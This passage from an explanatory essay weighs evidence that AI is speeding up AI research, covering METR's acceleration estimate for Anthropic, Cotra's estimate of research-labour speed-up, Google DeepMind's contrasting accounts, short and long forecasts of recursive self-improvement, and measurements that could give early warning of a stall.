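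The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's recent acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

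METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

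If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the overall figure. If algorithms and training compute each contributed half of past progress, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If σ is 1 and researchers and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much research labour. Cotra considers a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

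If σ were 0.5, as in the first column of the earlier table, more research labour alone could at most double research effort, so it could not make algorithms improve three times as fast. METR's finding is therefore evidence against a compute bottleneck that severe, if AI labour caused most of the acceleration.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, close to the estimate of ten. That agreement deserves little weight, because METR criticised a similar staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions in a review of an earlier Anthropic report in May, and noted that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

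### Google DeepMind's two accounts

By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

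Both accounts could be true. AI may contribute a great deal without speeding up overall progress if new ideas are getting harder to find. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. The October report is the better evidence on whether progress has accelerated, because it assessed that question directly.

### Short and long forecasts

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's report moved many people towards shorter forecasts. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. That is much sooner than most outside researchers had projected. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May, before METR's assessment, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

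Ege Erdil, who led the work on estimating *r*, expects a longer wait. Other forecasters were also cautious, though they made their estimates before METR's assessment. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters gave this an 8% chance.

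The case for the short forecasts is that AI research seems to have begun accelerating at a leading laboratory before AI could do all of it, and that METR found nothing likely to stop the acceleration soon. Companies are also using far more computing power for research work done by AI. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Better models could then take over the parts of research that people still do.

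The case for the long forecasts is that the measured gains are mostly on tasks with clear answers and may not extend to choosing research directions or to work that needs slow experiments in the physical world. A doubling over one year could also reflect a temporary speedup. The estimates of *r* and σ are too uncertain to show that acceleration would continue once AI had found the easier improvements.

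The evidence favours those who expect no general stall in the next year or so, because METR looked directly for bottlenecks. The evidence for later years is much weaker. METR examined only one company, and the field as a whole may have accelerated less, given the 1.4 estimate for all developers.

### How to detect a stall early

A capabilities index would show a stall only after new models had begun to disappoint. Several other measurements could give earlier warning, most of which Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish:

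- Growth in algorithmic efficiency, compared with growth in research effort. If effort rises tenfold and efficiency grows no faster than before, returns are falling. This requires the training compute of new models, which has been uncertain since 2024.
- Spending on staff, experiments and AI research labour. If σ is low, experiments will take a growing share of the budget as AI labour becomes abundant.
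- Gains from the same new method at several model sizes. If improvements found in small experiments increasingly fail in large ones, AI researchers will depend more on scarce computing.
- Progress by component. Rapid gains in code that runs on chips, with little change in model design or data, would suggest a temporary spurt. If such code already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, it can only double.
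- The increase in research productivity with each new model, preferably from a randomised trial instead of a staff survey.

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, using AI for the labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper version would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Their answers, together with current progress, fill in a two-by-two table. If doubling the researchers would add almost nothing but doubling both would add a great deal, computing is already the bottleneck.
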